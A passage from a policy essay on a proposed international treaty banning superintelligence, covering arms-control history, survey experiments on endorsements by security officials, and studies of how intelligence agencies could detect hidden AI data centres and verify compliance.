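The treaty succeeded without him, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. A mine ban protects farmers in Cambodia even if the United States does not join, but a ban on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

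### Intelligence services as back channels

Officials from rival intelligence services have sometimes carried messages that diplomats could not. In 1961 and 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met repeatedly with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington. They discussed a test ban, among many other subjects, and Bolshakov delivered the first of Khrushchev's private letters to the president.

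Kennedy and Khrushchev kept writing to each other, and in October 1962 Kennedy said he was glad to have a channel for speaking privately and frankly, and that they were closer to agreement on nuclear testing than on other issues (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). According to Burr and Montford, secret messages among Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, along with a conciliatory speech Kennedy gave in June 1963, got the talks moving again.

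Bolshakov was no longer part of it by then. In 1962 he had assured the Kennedys that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, and American spy planes then photographed nuclear missiles there. He had probably believed what he said, but the Kennedys could not use a messenger whose own government had deceived him, or who had deceived them.

In the 1980s the CIA and the KGB, the Soviet security service, opened a direct line called Gavrilov. According to Milton Bearden, a former CIA officer who used it, senior officers met in neutral cities such as Vienna to ask about missing colleagues and try to stop spy quarrels from becoming crises. Published accounts don't show that Gavrilov carried treaty terms, so it is weak evidence that spies can negotiate. It better supports the claim that two hostile services can agree to answer each other's urgent questions, which is roughly what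 the incident channel in the US–China AI dialogue would require.

The United States and China have also worked together on monitoring. After the United States lost its posts in Iran, Deng Xiaoping agreed to let the CIA help set up two stations in Xinjiang, in western China. The stations were working by the early 1980s, only a few years after the two countries established diplomatic relations. Chinese technicians ran American equipment that recorded Soviet missile tests, and both countries received the data, which helped the United States follow some of the tests it had previously watched from Iran.

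The two services could cooperate because they were watching a third country that both feared, whereas under an AI treaty they would mostly be watching each other. The closest parallel would be joint monitoring of companies or governments outside the agreement. Chinese and American officers might find that a much easier place to start than inspecting each other's data centres.

### What the cases have in common

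Apart from the back channels, there are six cases:

| Agreement | Serving US military leaders | What they or their allies received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Supported control, wanted to keep the bomb until it worked | American disarmament came last | The Soviet Union refused |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Opposed, then supported with conditions | Underground tests and three other safeguards | Senate approved, 80–19 |
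| SALT II, 1979 | Supported | The MX missile | Senate never voted |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Supported with conditions | Six safeguards | Senate rejected, 48–51 |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Opposed | No exception for Korea | US did not sign |
| New START, 2010 | Supported | About $85 billion promised for the weapons complex | Senate approved, 71–26 |

The Senate approved both treaties only after the president made concessions to win the support of the Joint Chiefs. But Carter and Clinton also won the Chiefs' support with concessions, and the Senate did not approve their treaties. Military backing looks close to necessary for an American arms treaty but is clearly not enough. Six cases cannot support much more than that, especially because presidents, parties and Soviet behaviour changed along with the generals' opinions.

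This selection of cases also makes the military look more decisive than it may be. Presidents seldom send the Senate a treaty that the Joint Chiefs openly oppose, so the treaties that reach a vote mostly have their support already. An idea that generals stop in private may leave no treaty for historians to study. Presidents can also sometimes ignore the Chiefs. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons although the Chiefs wanted to keep the programme, and the Senate later unanimously approved the treaty banning them. Few officers thought they would ever use those weapons, so the military lost little by giving them up.

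Almost all of this evidence comes from American archives. Outsiders can read far fewer memos from the Soviet generals who had views on the test ban, or from the Chinese generals who will have views on AI.

### Where AI differs from warheads

In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set conditions for accepting a test ban, and their successors could easily apply the same conditions to an AI treaty. The Chiefs wanted a quick way out, and the test ban treaty let either side leave on 90 days' notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty requires a year's notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. Today's Chiefs would probably want terms closer to those of 1963. But a country could restart a paused training run within days of leaving, so an easy exit would make an AI treaty far less useful.

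The Joint Chiefs also insisted that successful cheating must not seriously change the balance of power. In 1963 they could accept the risk of cheating because a few secret tests would have improved some Soviet weapons without deciding a war. Advocates of an AI treaty believe that a single secret project could produce a system more powerful than any army. If today's Chiefs agree, they have a good reason to reject any treaty whose monitoring might miss one project. Advocates can answer that the cheater would lose control of the system and die along with everyone else, but that will persuade only generals who already believe that superintelligence can't be controlled.

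The concession made to the military in 1963, permission to keep testing underground, would also be much more dangerous in an AI treaty. Underground tests let the military keep what it valued most without defeating the treaty's main public purpose, because explosions deep under Nevada released little fallout. The closest equivalent in AI would be an exemption for secret military training runs, and one such run could produce what the treaty is meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to offer something else, such as money for cyber defence or generous access to the AI systems the treaty allows.

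Supporters of an AI treaty would also have to win over more groups than Kennedy did for the 1963 test ban. The government owned the warheads, so he could satisfy the main American interests by talking to the Joint Chiefs, the laboratories and a few senators. Under an AI treaty, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and their investors would give up a large part of their expected profits. They have their own lobbyists and access to the president, and no promise to the Pentagon would compensate them.

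Better detection would be the easiest of the four safeguards to copy. The NSA and other agencies would receive money and staff to find hidden data centres, and every improvement would strengthen the treaty. Chinese officials would worry that the same equipment could be used for spying, as Khrushchev did when he refused to admit American inspectors to the Soviet Union. But an American president could fund much of this work before any negotiation began, and the intelligence agencies could then tell senators how well the detection worked.

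## Survey experiments: does backing from security figures change opinion?

Historians can't separate the generals' effect on the New START vote from that of the money Obama promised, but a survey experiment can separate such influences. Researchers describe a policy, change one detail, such as whether military leaders support it, and randomly assign each respondent one version to read. With enough respondents, the groups have a similar mix of ages, parties and opinions, so if one group likes the policy better, the changed detail is very probably the reason.

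Political scientists have used survey experiments to test how public opinion responds to generals' views on wars and to the reputations of presidents who make peace with a rival. A short search found no experiment in which a general or an intelligence chief endorsed AI regulation or an AI treaty, so the case for such endorsements rests on analogy with these studies.

### What a general's opinion is worth

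In the summer of 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults about using force abroad in real and hypothetical situations. Some respondents read that military leaders favoured the action, others read that the leaders opposed it, and the rest read nothing about the military's view (Brookings, *Which Military Opinions to Listen To*). Military opposition reduced support by 7 percentage points and military backing raised it by 3, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2013).

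Suppose half of the people who read nothing about the generals supported an intervention. Support would then be 53% among people who read that the generals backed it and 43% among those who read that the generals opposed it. Opposition accounts for seven points of that ten-point difference. If the same were true of an AI treaty, campaigners would gain more by keeping serving officers from attacking it than by recruiting more retired officers to endorse it. The respondents also read only one military view at a time. In a real treaty debate they would hear from former officials on both sides, as senators did in 1999, and each endorsement would presumably have less effect.

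*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) used nearly 12,000 interviews and again found that generals' opposition changed opinion more than their support did. The generals' views mattered mainly because they made a mission seem more or less legitimate, and less because they changed people's estimate of whether it would succeed. That is mildly encouraging for advocates, since a general could make a treaty seem legitimate without being an expert on AI. But the study covered the use of force, a subject "squarely within the zone of military expertise". Voters may trust a general on whether the country could defend itself under a treaty but ignore them on whether an AI system could escape its developers.

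Republicans responded most to the generals in 2012, when a Democrat was president. In a June 2019 survey, with Trump in office, Republicans deferred to the military less than Democrats did. People may value generals partly as a check on a president they dislike. If so, generals who disagreed with Trump about AI would mainly persuade Democrats, whose senators have usually been more willing to vote for arms control.

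Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on issues including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. On the least polarised issues, people changed their minds even when the message came from an unnamed expert or one from the other party. On the most polarised issues, only messages attributed to a party had any effect. AI regulation still looks more like the least polarised issues. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that respondents' political ideology did not predict whether they supported regulation. A security official's endorsement might therefore still persuade people in both parties, but probably not for long if Trump made opposition to an AI treaty a test of loyalty.

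### Does it take a hawk to make peace?

Americans often say that only Nixon could go to China. Voters knew him as a fierce anti-communist, so they could trust that he was not going out of weakness. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea with several experiments. They found that hawks, leaders with a reputation for favouring force, have an advantage at home when they seek reconciliation with an enemy.

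Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran an experiment in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, who faces a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, whether he was a Republican or a Democrat, and whether he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises as a peaceful gesture or left things as they were. Respondents then reported whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

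Compared with doing nothing, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, giving the hawk a 23-point advantage. Comparing the increases, rather than total disapproval, allows for the possibility that respondents simply prefer hawks whatever they do. Many people also assume that a hawk is a Republican, so randomising the president's party helps separate the effect of being a hawk from the effect of party.

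With about 300 people in each of the four main groups, chance could shift the 23-point figure by roughly 11 points either way. The advantage is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. Mattes and Weeks do not break down the results by respondents' party in the 2018 account, so readers cannot tell from it whether the hawk reassured Republicans more than Democrats.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, and the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, respondents still lowered their approval of the dove but raised their approval of the hawk. They were more confident that the hawk's policy served the national interest, and they also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

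The experiment by Mattes and Weeks is better evidence for the Coalition for a Baruch Plan's choice of Trump than for recruiting generals, because it varied the president's reputation, not an adviser's. In 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation would probably help him sell a deal with North Korea at home. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted this in a companion article. An AI treaty would have at least one advantage over Richards's withdrawal of troops from the Arctic, which got nothing in return, because the treaty would also bind China.

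A hawkish leader may have more trouble persuading a foreign rival to reciprocate. In a 2021 experiment, Americans read that a Russian president had closed one of his seven Arctic bases. About 30% wanted the United States to close bases in return if he was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. They trusted the dove more. In a second version, in which Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic, fewer than 20% wanted to respond in kind to either leader. If Chinese officials reason in the same way, a hawkish US president could reassure American voters but make Beijing suspicious. China is behind in AI, so it might also be reluctant to make concessions to any president, hawk or dove.

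### What a dove must pay for a hawk's support

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz developed their doubts about the Nixon story in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). They built a mathematical model of how a president gets a treaty through the Senate and compared it with four US–Russian arms agreements, but did not run a survey. They argue that a dove can usually get a treaty approved too, but has to give senators more in return.

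The model starts from how much a politician wants to spend on defence. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival spends *r*, a politician values the result as

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for. The number *g* measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so hawks have a high *g*.

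Suppose both countries spend 25%. A politician with a *g* of 1 is content with that. One with a *g* of 0.64 would rather spend 15%, even if the rival cut nothing, and one with a *g* of 1.44 would rather spend 35%. A dovish president would therefore be happy to sign a treaty that the other side was going to break. Senators know this, so they learn little from the president's signature about whether the treaty is safe.

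Senators can learn whether an arms treaty is safe from a hawkish colleague who has studied the intelligence and would never accept unsafe cuts. That gives the colleague bargaining power. President Carter needed Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom others trusted on defence, to support SALT II. Carter had requested 3% annual growth in the defence budget after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5%. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of around 4%, and Nunn reportedly leaned towards the treaty until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the debate. Nixon had also bought new weapons to win support for SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had promised what it was "determined to do anyway".

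Kreps and colleagues argue that an endorsement can still persuade people after the president has paid for it, because they can learn something about the treaty from the price. For example, an informed hawk might support a sound treaty in return for $10 billion of new weapons, but want $40 billion to support one that Russia was likely to break. Other senators who see a $10 billion deal can conclude that the treaty is sound, while a $40 billion deal should worry them. A hawk's support is valuable because the hawk knows the facts and is hard to please. A high price does not make that support more valuable, and it would be most convincing from a hawk who asked for nothing.

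The argument works only if senators can see the payment and the endorser knows the facts, and neither is certain with an AI treaty. A president could pay an intelligence agency through its classified budget, which few senators would see in detail. The retired leaders who signed the superintelligence statement have lost their regular access to secret assessments, so senators would learn less from their support than they did from Nunn's.

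A president's hawkishness can also make an endorser unnecessary. In the model, a moderately hawkish president would sign only a safe treaty, so senators can trust the signature, though Kreps and colleagues add that every president still needs the Joint Chiefs. The most hawkish kind of president never signs, because even the smallest cut the rival would accept is too much. Trump may well be that kind of president on AI, since he cancelled a signing ceremony over a 90-day review of finished AI models. If so, security officials would help campaigners mainly by changing his view of the danger, which neither this model nor the Richards experiment covers.

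The history fits the model reasonably well. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia. Obama's New START was similar in many ways, and he had promised to modernise the arsenal, but only 32% of the Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 90% of Democrats. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two votes, though, so Obama's reputation is only part of the explanation. Kreps and colleagues also warn that bargaining gets harder on issues where interest groups lobby Congress, because the president has to satisfy more people and has less of an information advantage. AI companies lobby heavily and know far more about their models than the president does.

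### Experiments and polls on AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two policy packages whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature attracts people. Respondents in the seven countries preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national regulation. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. These results are encouraging for treaty advocates, but the packages included no endorsers and no named rival who might cheat.

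The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, according to *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's web summary. The poll can't show whether mentioning national security lowered support, because the questions proposed different policies, and some made people choose between two options while others asked only whether they supported one. To test the framing, the institute would have to describe the same policy in two ways, each to a randomly chosen group.

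Mentioning a rival can also increase support for building AI. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% did when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Republicans in the same survey were more optimistic than Democrats about AI's effect on national security, so the voters a hawkish endorser is meant to reassure may see less need for a treaty.

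Americans seem willing to accept losing some of their country's lead in AI. In a RAND poll, they said American dominance in AI was important to the national interest. But when Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters to choose in February 2026, they preferred rules for AI even if the country might fall behind China. People can hold both opinions, but a treaty's opponents will quote the first poll and its supporters the second.

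### Testing politicians and officials

Voters may not matter much to a treaty's fate. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey taken just before the vote on New START, in which most Americans supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Campaigners are mostly trying to persuade a few dozen people. Researchers have occasionally run experiments on politicians. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, for example, asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what the members read about public opinion (*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*).

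The nearest AI experiment is by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, according to a summary republished by The Living Library. Expert information raised engagement, measured by clicks on the material and webinar sign-ups, by 28%, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 responded to the plain email, about 13 would respond to either of the others. Clicks don't measure legislators' opinions, and someone who reads about Chinese competition may end up wanting the United States to race China.

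Adam Zelizer's experiment was closer to what ControlAI does. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he described briefing about 75 state legislators in person in a southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of colleagues he had not. He found that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, and that the cues change when those colleagues learn something new. This gives treaty advocates a reason to spend more time with the few members who specialise in intelligence or defence than with a long list of offices. But most state bills are easier to explain than a treaty with China, and the legislators had no classified briefings to weigh against his.

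Experiments on unelected officials are rarer still. Lin-Greenberg observes in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2022) that most research on public opinion and foreign policy concentrates on elected politicians and overlooks the officials who formulate policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has begun to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts about the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control (Tkeshelashvili, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which published the superintelligence statement, supports the work. Researchers could use a similar survey to show officials the same treaty proposal, with a former NSA director's endorsement on half of the copies.

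## Technical studies: could intelligence agencies monitor an AI treaty?

Senators would soon ask a former NSA director who endorsed an AI treaty whether the United States could catch China cheating. Outside researchers have tried to answer this using what they know about buildings, chips and electricity. Their studies suggest that intelligence agencies would probably find a very large secret data centre but could easily miss a small one. This is a problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, because a small data centre would be enough to violate it.

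### Finding a hidden data centre

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can often recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this gets harder as data centres get smaller. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or equivalent chips, draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or water chillers that normally serve a much larger one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found at hospitals and supermarkets.

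Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP:

| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A very large cooling plant and a substation | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | 28 hours |
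| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

These training times assume that the chips run at their full rated speed, and real training runs might take twice as long. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect only clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more. Even at half speed, a cluster of about 1,000 H100s would reach the banned amount of training compute in under a month.

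The detection limit is based on one open test, in which a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Spy satellites take better pictures than those used in the test, so the real limit may be lower.

A looser ban would be much easier to monitor. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years to reach. But Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Negotiators would have to give up some of that safety margin to get a limit that satellites could help enforce.

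All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a country could hide AI chips in sealed pods on the seabed. In open coastal water, currents would disperse the heat from 100,000 H100s, and a thermal satellite would probably not detect it. A listening buoy could pick up the hum of the pods' transformers only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which would usually put it inside the other country's territorial waters. Wind farms and ships' generators also hum at the same pitch.

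Construction would be easier to spot, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay a suitable power cable. Repairs would also be a serious problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and a technician can't walk into a sealed pod to replace a cable. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

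### Electricity records and chip sales

Satellite images can also show the transmission lines and substations that supply a large data centre. Electricity records would show more, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after work. But an agency can get another country's records only with that country's cooperation or by stealing them.

Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. A government could also keep a data centre off the electricity grid by building a private power plant at the site.

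Chip sales are easier to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. After allowing for others that investigators could probably trace, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million remain unaccounted for.

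Some of those chips may already be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret cluster. Agencies can look for smuggled chips through informants, bank records and repair shops, but smugglers can use front companies and split their purchases.

New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and track it to a monitored data centre. If that worked, agencies would need to find only the chips that governments had hidden before the treaty began. Agencies therefore have a good reason to start counting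 chips now, which they can do without an agreement with Beijing.

### Training runs and secret research

When an owner has declared a data centre, the difficulty is finding out what its chips are doing. The draft would let companies keep running existing models but not train large new ones, and the building would look the same in satellite images either way. An agency might find out which is happening by hacking the operator or recruiting an engineer. The operator could try to hide a training run by mixing it with permitted work or describing it as something else.

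*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how verifiers could check an operator's claims if the operator gave them access. The operator would declare which programs it had run and on what data. Verifiers would rerun some of that work on computers they trusted and compare the results. They would also use power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total computation. A total far above the declared amount would suggest secret work. The method still has unsolved technical problems, and it could miss a small violation because power use gives only a rough estimate.

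Simpler measures could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them. Such monitoring would make it hard to move chips to a hidden site, but it wouldn't show what the remaining chips were computing.

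Research on better algorithms is the hardest activity to monitor because it needs few people and little equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. An agency could track where they work, interview them and try to intercept their messages. But a government could put a dozen good researchers in a medical AI laboratory and give them a secret second project. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over more of the research, leaving fewer people who could reveal it.

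Secret research would also make secret data centres harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If a hidden team kept up that pace, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 after two years, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

### How the draft treaty would use intelligence

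The draft would give agencies a list of each country's AI chip clusters to check their findings against. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100s, with its location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Leaving a cluster off the list would itself be a violation, so an agency that found an unlisted cluster would not have to prove what it was for.

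Article X of the later draft allows each country to check the others by national technical means, and forbids interference and deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues took this wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when a promise not to interfere mainly protected satellites. Their definition of national technical means also includes interception and cyber operations. If Chinese hackers broke into an American data centre to check compliance, its owner could arguably violate the treaty by shutting them out. The article protects only methods consistent with international law, but lawyers disagree about what that law permits in cyberspace. Negotiators would need to list the protected methods, and intelligence agencies on both sides would be reluctant to help write that list.

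A country that suspected cheating could ask for an explanation, which the other country would have to give within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the United States and China both approved, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the one that requested the visit would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

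Inspectors would recognise a data centre as soon as they walked in, and nobody could quietly remove 10,000 chips overnight. But a cluster of that size could nearly finish a banned training run within 24 hours, so inspections would work best while a site was still under construction. A bigger weakness is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The majority vote in the institute's earlier text would have prevented this.

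The rest of Article X covers whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Governments would have to protect them from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and treat as void any confidentiality agreement that prevented someone from reporting a violation. An American contractor who revealed a secret Pentagon training run to the treaty's technical body would have a right to protection, although American law might treat this as espionage. Security agencies would probably resist this clause more than any other in the article. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers but noted that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

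### How much agencies could do alone

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the missile agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means, such as satellites. Satellites could count missile silos well enough, but they cannot count chips inside a building, so an AI treaty would need much more cooperation from the start.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an AI agreement: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think any one of these could in principle verify an agreement if governments developed it fully. National intelligence is the easiest to use without the other side's help, but they say its effectiveness is unclear. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because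 a determined government could hide from them.

The studies disagree more about informants. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every cluster size, partly because they expect governments to sign such a treaty only when fear of AI is widespread. Baker and colleagues think the result would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The second assumption is safer for a secret military project, where a government can choose people who believe in the work and watch them closely. Secrecy would be much harder to maintain at a commercial laboratory with hundreds of staff.

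Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that inspectors could control chips whose location they know. In the worst case, someone could switch off the power and inspectors could check that it stayed off. They consider hidden clusters the most likely point of failure. Intelligence agencies would therefore have the hardest job in the treaty, which is finding those clusters. Inspectors can't take over that job because they need to know where to go.

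### Three sources and a thousand innocent buildings

No study gives reliable odds that a particular agency would find a particular site, but invented numbers can show how several weak sources combine. Suppose one secret cluster of 10,000 H100s exists. In any year, satellites have a 30% chance of finding it, human sources 20%, and intercepted communications 25%. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

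1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.58

Each source would probably fail on its own, but together they have a 58% chance of catching the project within one year and an 82% chance within two. If the government could finish the site and the training run in three months, the chance of catching it in time would be only about 20%.

However, the sources may not be independent. A government that put the cluster in a mine, kept it off the internet and staffed it with trusted soldiers would weaken all three sources at once. If each source's yearly chance of detecting the cluster fell to 5%, the combined chance would be 14%.

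Agencies would also suspect innocent buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and many factories use power in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 innocent sites that could be mistaken for the secret cluster, and each source wrongly flags seven of them a year, again independently. The results depend heavily on how much evidence an agency requires before it raises an alarm:

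| Evidence required | Yearly chance of flagging the real cluster | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 58% | About 21 | About 3% |
| At least two sources | 16% | About one every seven years | About half |

If one source were enough to request an inspection, false alarms alone would use up the draft's 20 inspections a year. The agency would rarely raise a false alarm if it waited for two sources, but it would probably miss the cluster. Even the table's "about half" assumes that a secret cluster certainly exists. If the chance of that were only one in ten, about nine in ten alarms would be false even with two sources.

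This is why inspections are valuable to an intelligence agency. If it can easily check a suspicious building, it can follow up even weak leads. Regular visits to smelters and other likely hiding places that don't count toward the limit of 20 would help more than a slightly better satellite.

### Secret evidence and the inspectors in Iraq

An agency that wanted an inspection would have to convince other people that its evidence was good. That is difficult if revealing the source would lead the other government to arrest an engineer or shut down a phone tap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. In 1993 its governors saw American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and backed a special inspection, which North Korea refused. Information from a human source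 is harder to share than a photograph. Many intelligence-sharing arrangements also bar a recipient from passing material on without permission from the agency that supplied it.

The draft treaty makes this problem worse, because its technical body would share everything it received with both governments. If the text is taken literally, a CIA tip about a hidden Chinese data centre would go straight to Beijing. The CIA would presumably withhold its best evidence, or share it only just before an inspection.

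The UN inspections in Iraq show the opposite danger, that an agency will use inspectors to collect secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission searched Iraq for banned weapons. It borrowed staff, equipment and intelligence from governments, and its inspectors eavesdropped on Iraqi security forces to learn how they were hiding material. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's system of remote cameras and used it for three years to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission.

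Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. American officials said their help to the inspectors was meant to support disarmament. But the Iraqi forces that guarded suspected weapons sites also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about the sites could help someone who wanted to kill him.

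In 1999 a UN panel recommended that intelligence flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. The Special Commission's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, followed that rule. He found that much of the intelligence was poor. When his teams visited sites that intelligence services had recommended, they found something in only three cases, and none of it involved weapons of mass destruction.

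Researchers have proposed similar protections for AI inspections. Under the draft, inspectors who review a training run could not remove data or storage devices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any device that reads traffic between chips. After Iraq, Chinese officials would want to take such a device apart before letting Americans install it.

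The draft would nevertheless send inspectors' findings to American and Chinese intelligence, which goes against the main lesson of Iraq. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on judging compliance for themselves. The governments might accept a narrower rule, though, under which the technical body would share its conclusions and the measurements behind them but withhold building plans, staff names and the details of permitted research.

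### Deterrence by spying and sabotage

Security agencies could also use these abilities without a treaty, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore spy on the project and sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, if those failed, with attacks on power plants or data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured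 destruction, and argues that something like it already exists. It recommends that governments keep the situation stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses and by building large data centres away from cities.

Their plan has advantages for someone who doubts a treaty is possible. It doesn't require the Senate's consent or much trust in Beijing, and it relies on work intelligence agencies already know how to do. Large data centres are also hard to defend, so the threat of sabotage is believable.

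The main objection, made by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states can't monitor rival AI projects well enough to make such threats safely. A government that relies on sabotage has to find the rival's data centres, as Teague and colleagues also note, and then judge how close the project is to superintelligence. The number of chips is a poor guide to that if researchers make a sudden advance. Under mutual assured destruction, a country could wait until missiles were in the air before it retaliated, but a country trying to stop superintelligence would have to attack earlier, based on an estimate of the rival's progress.

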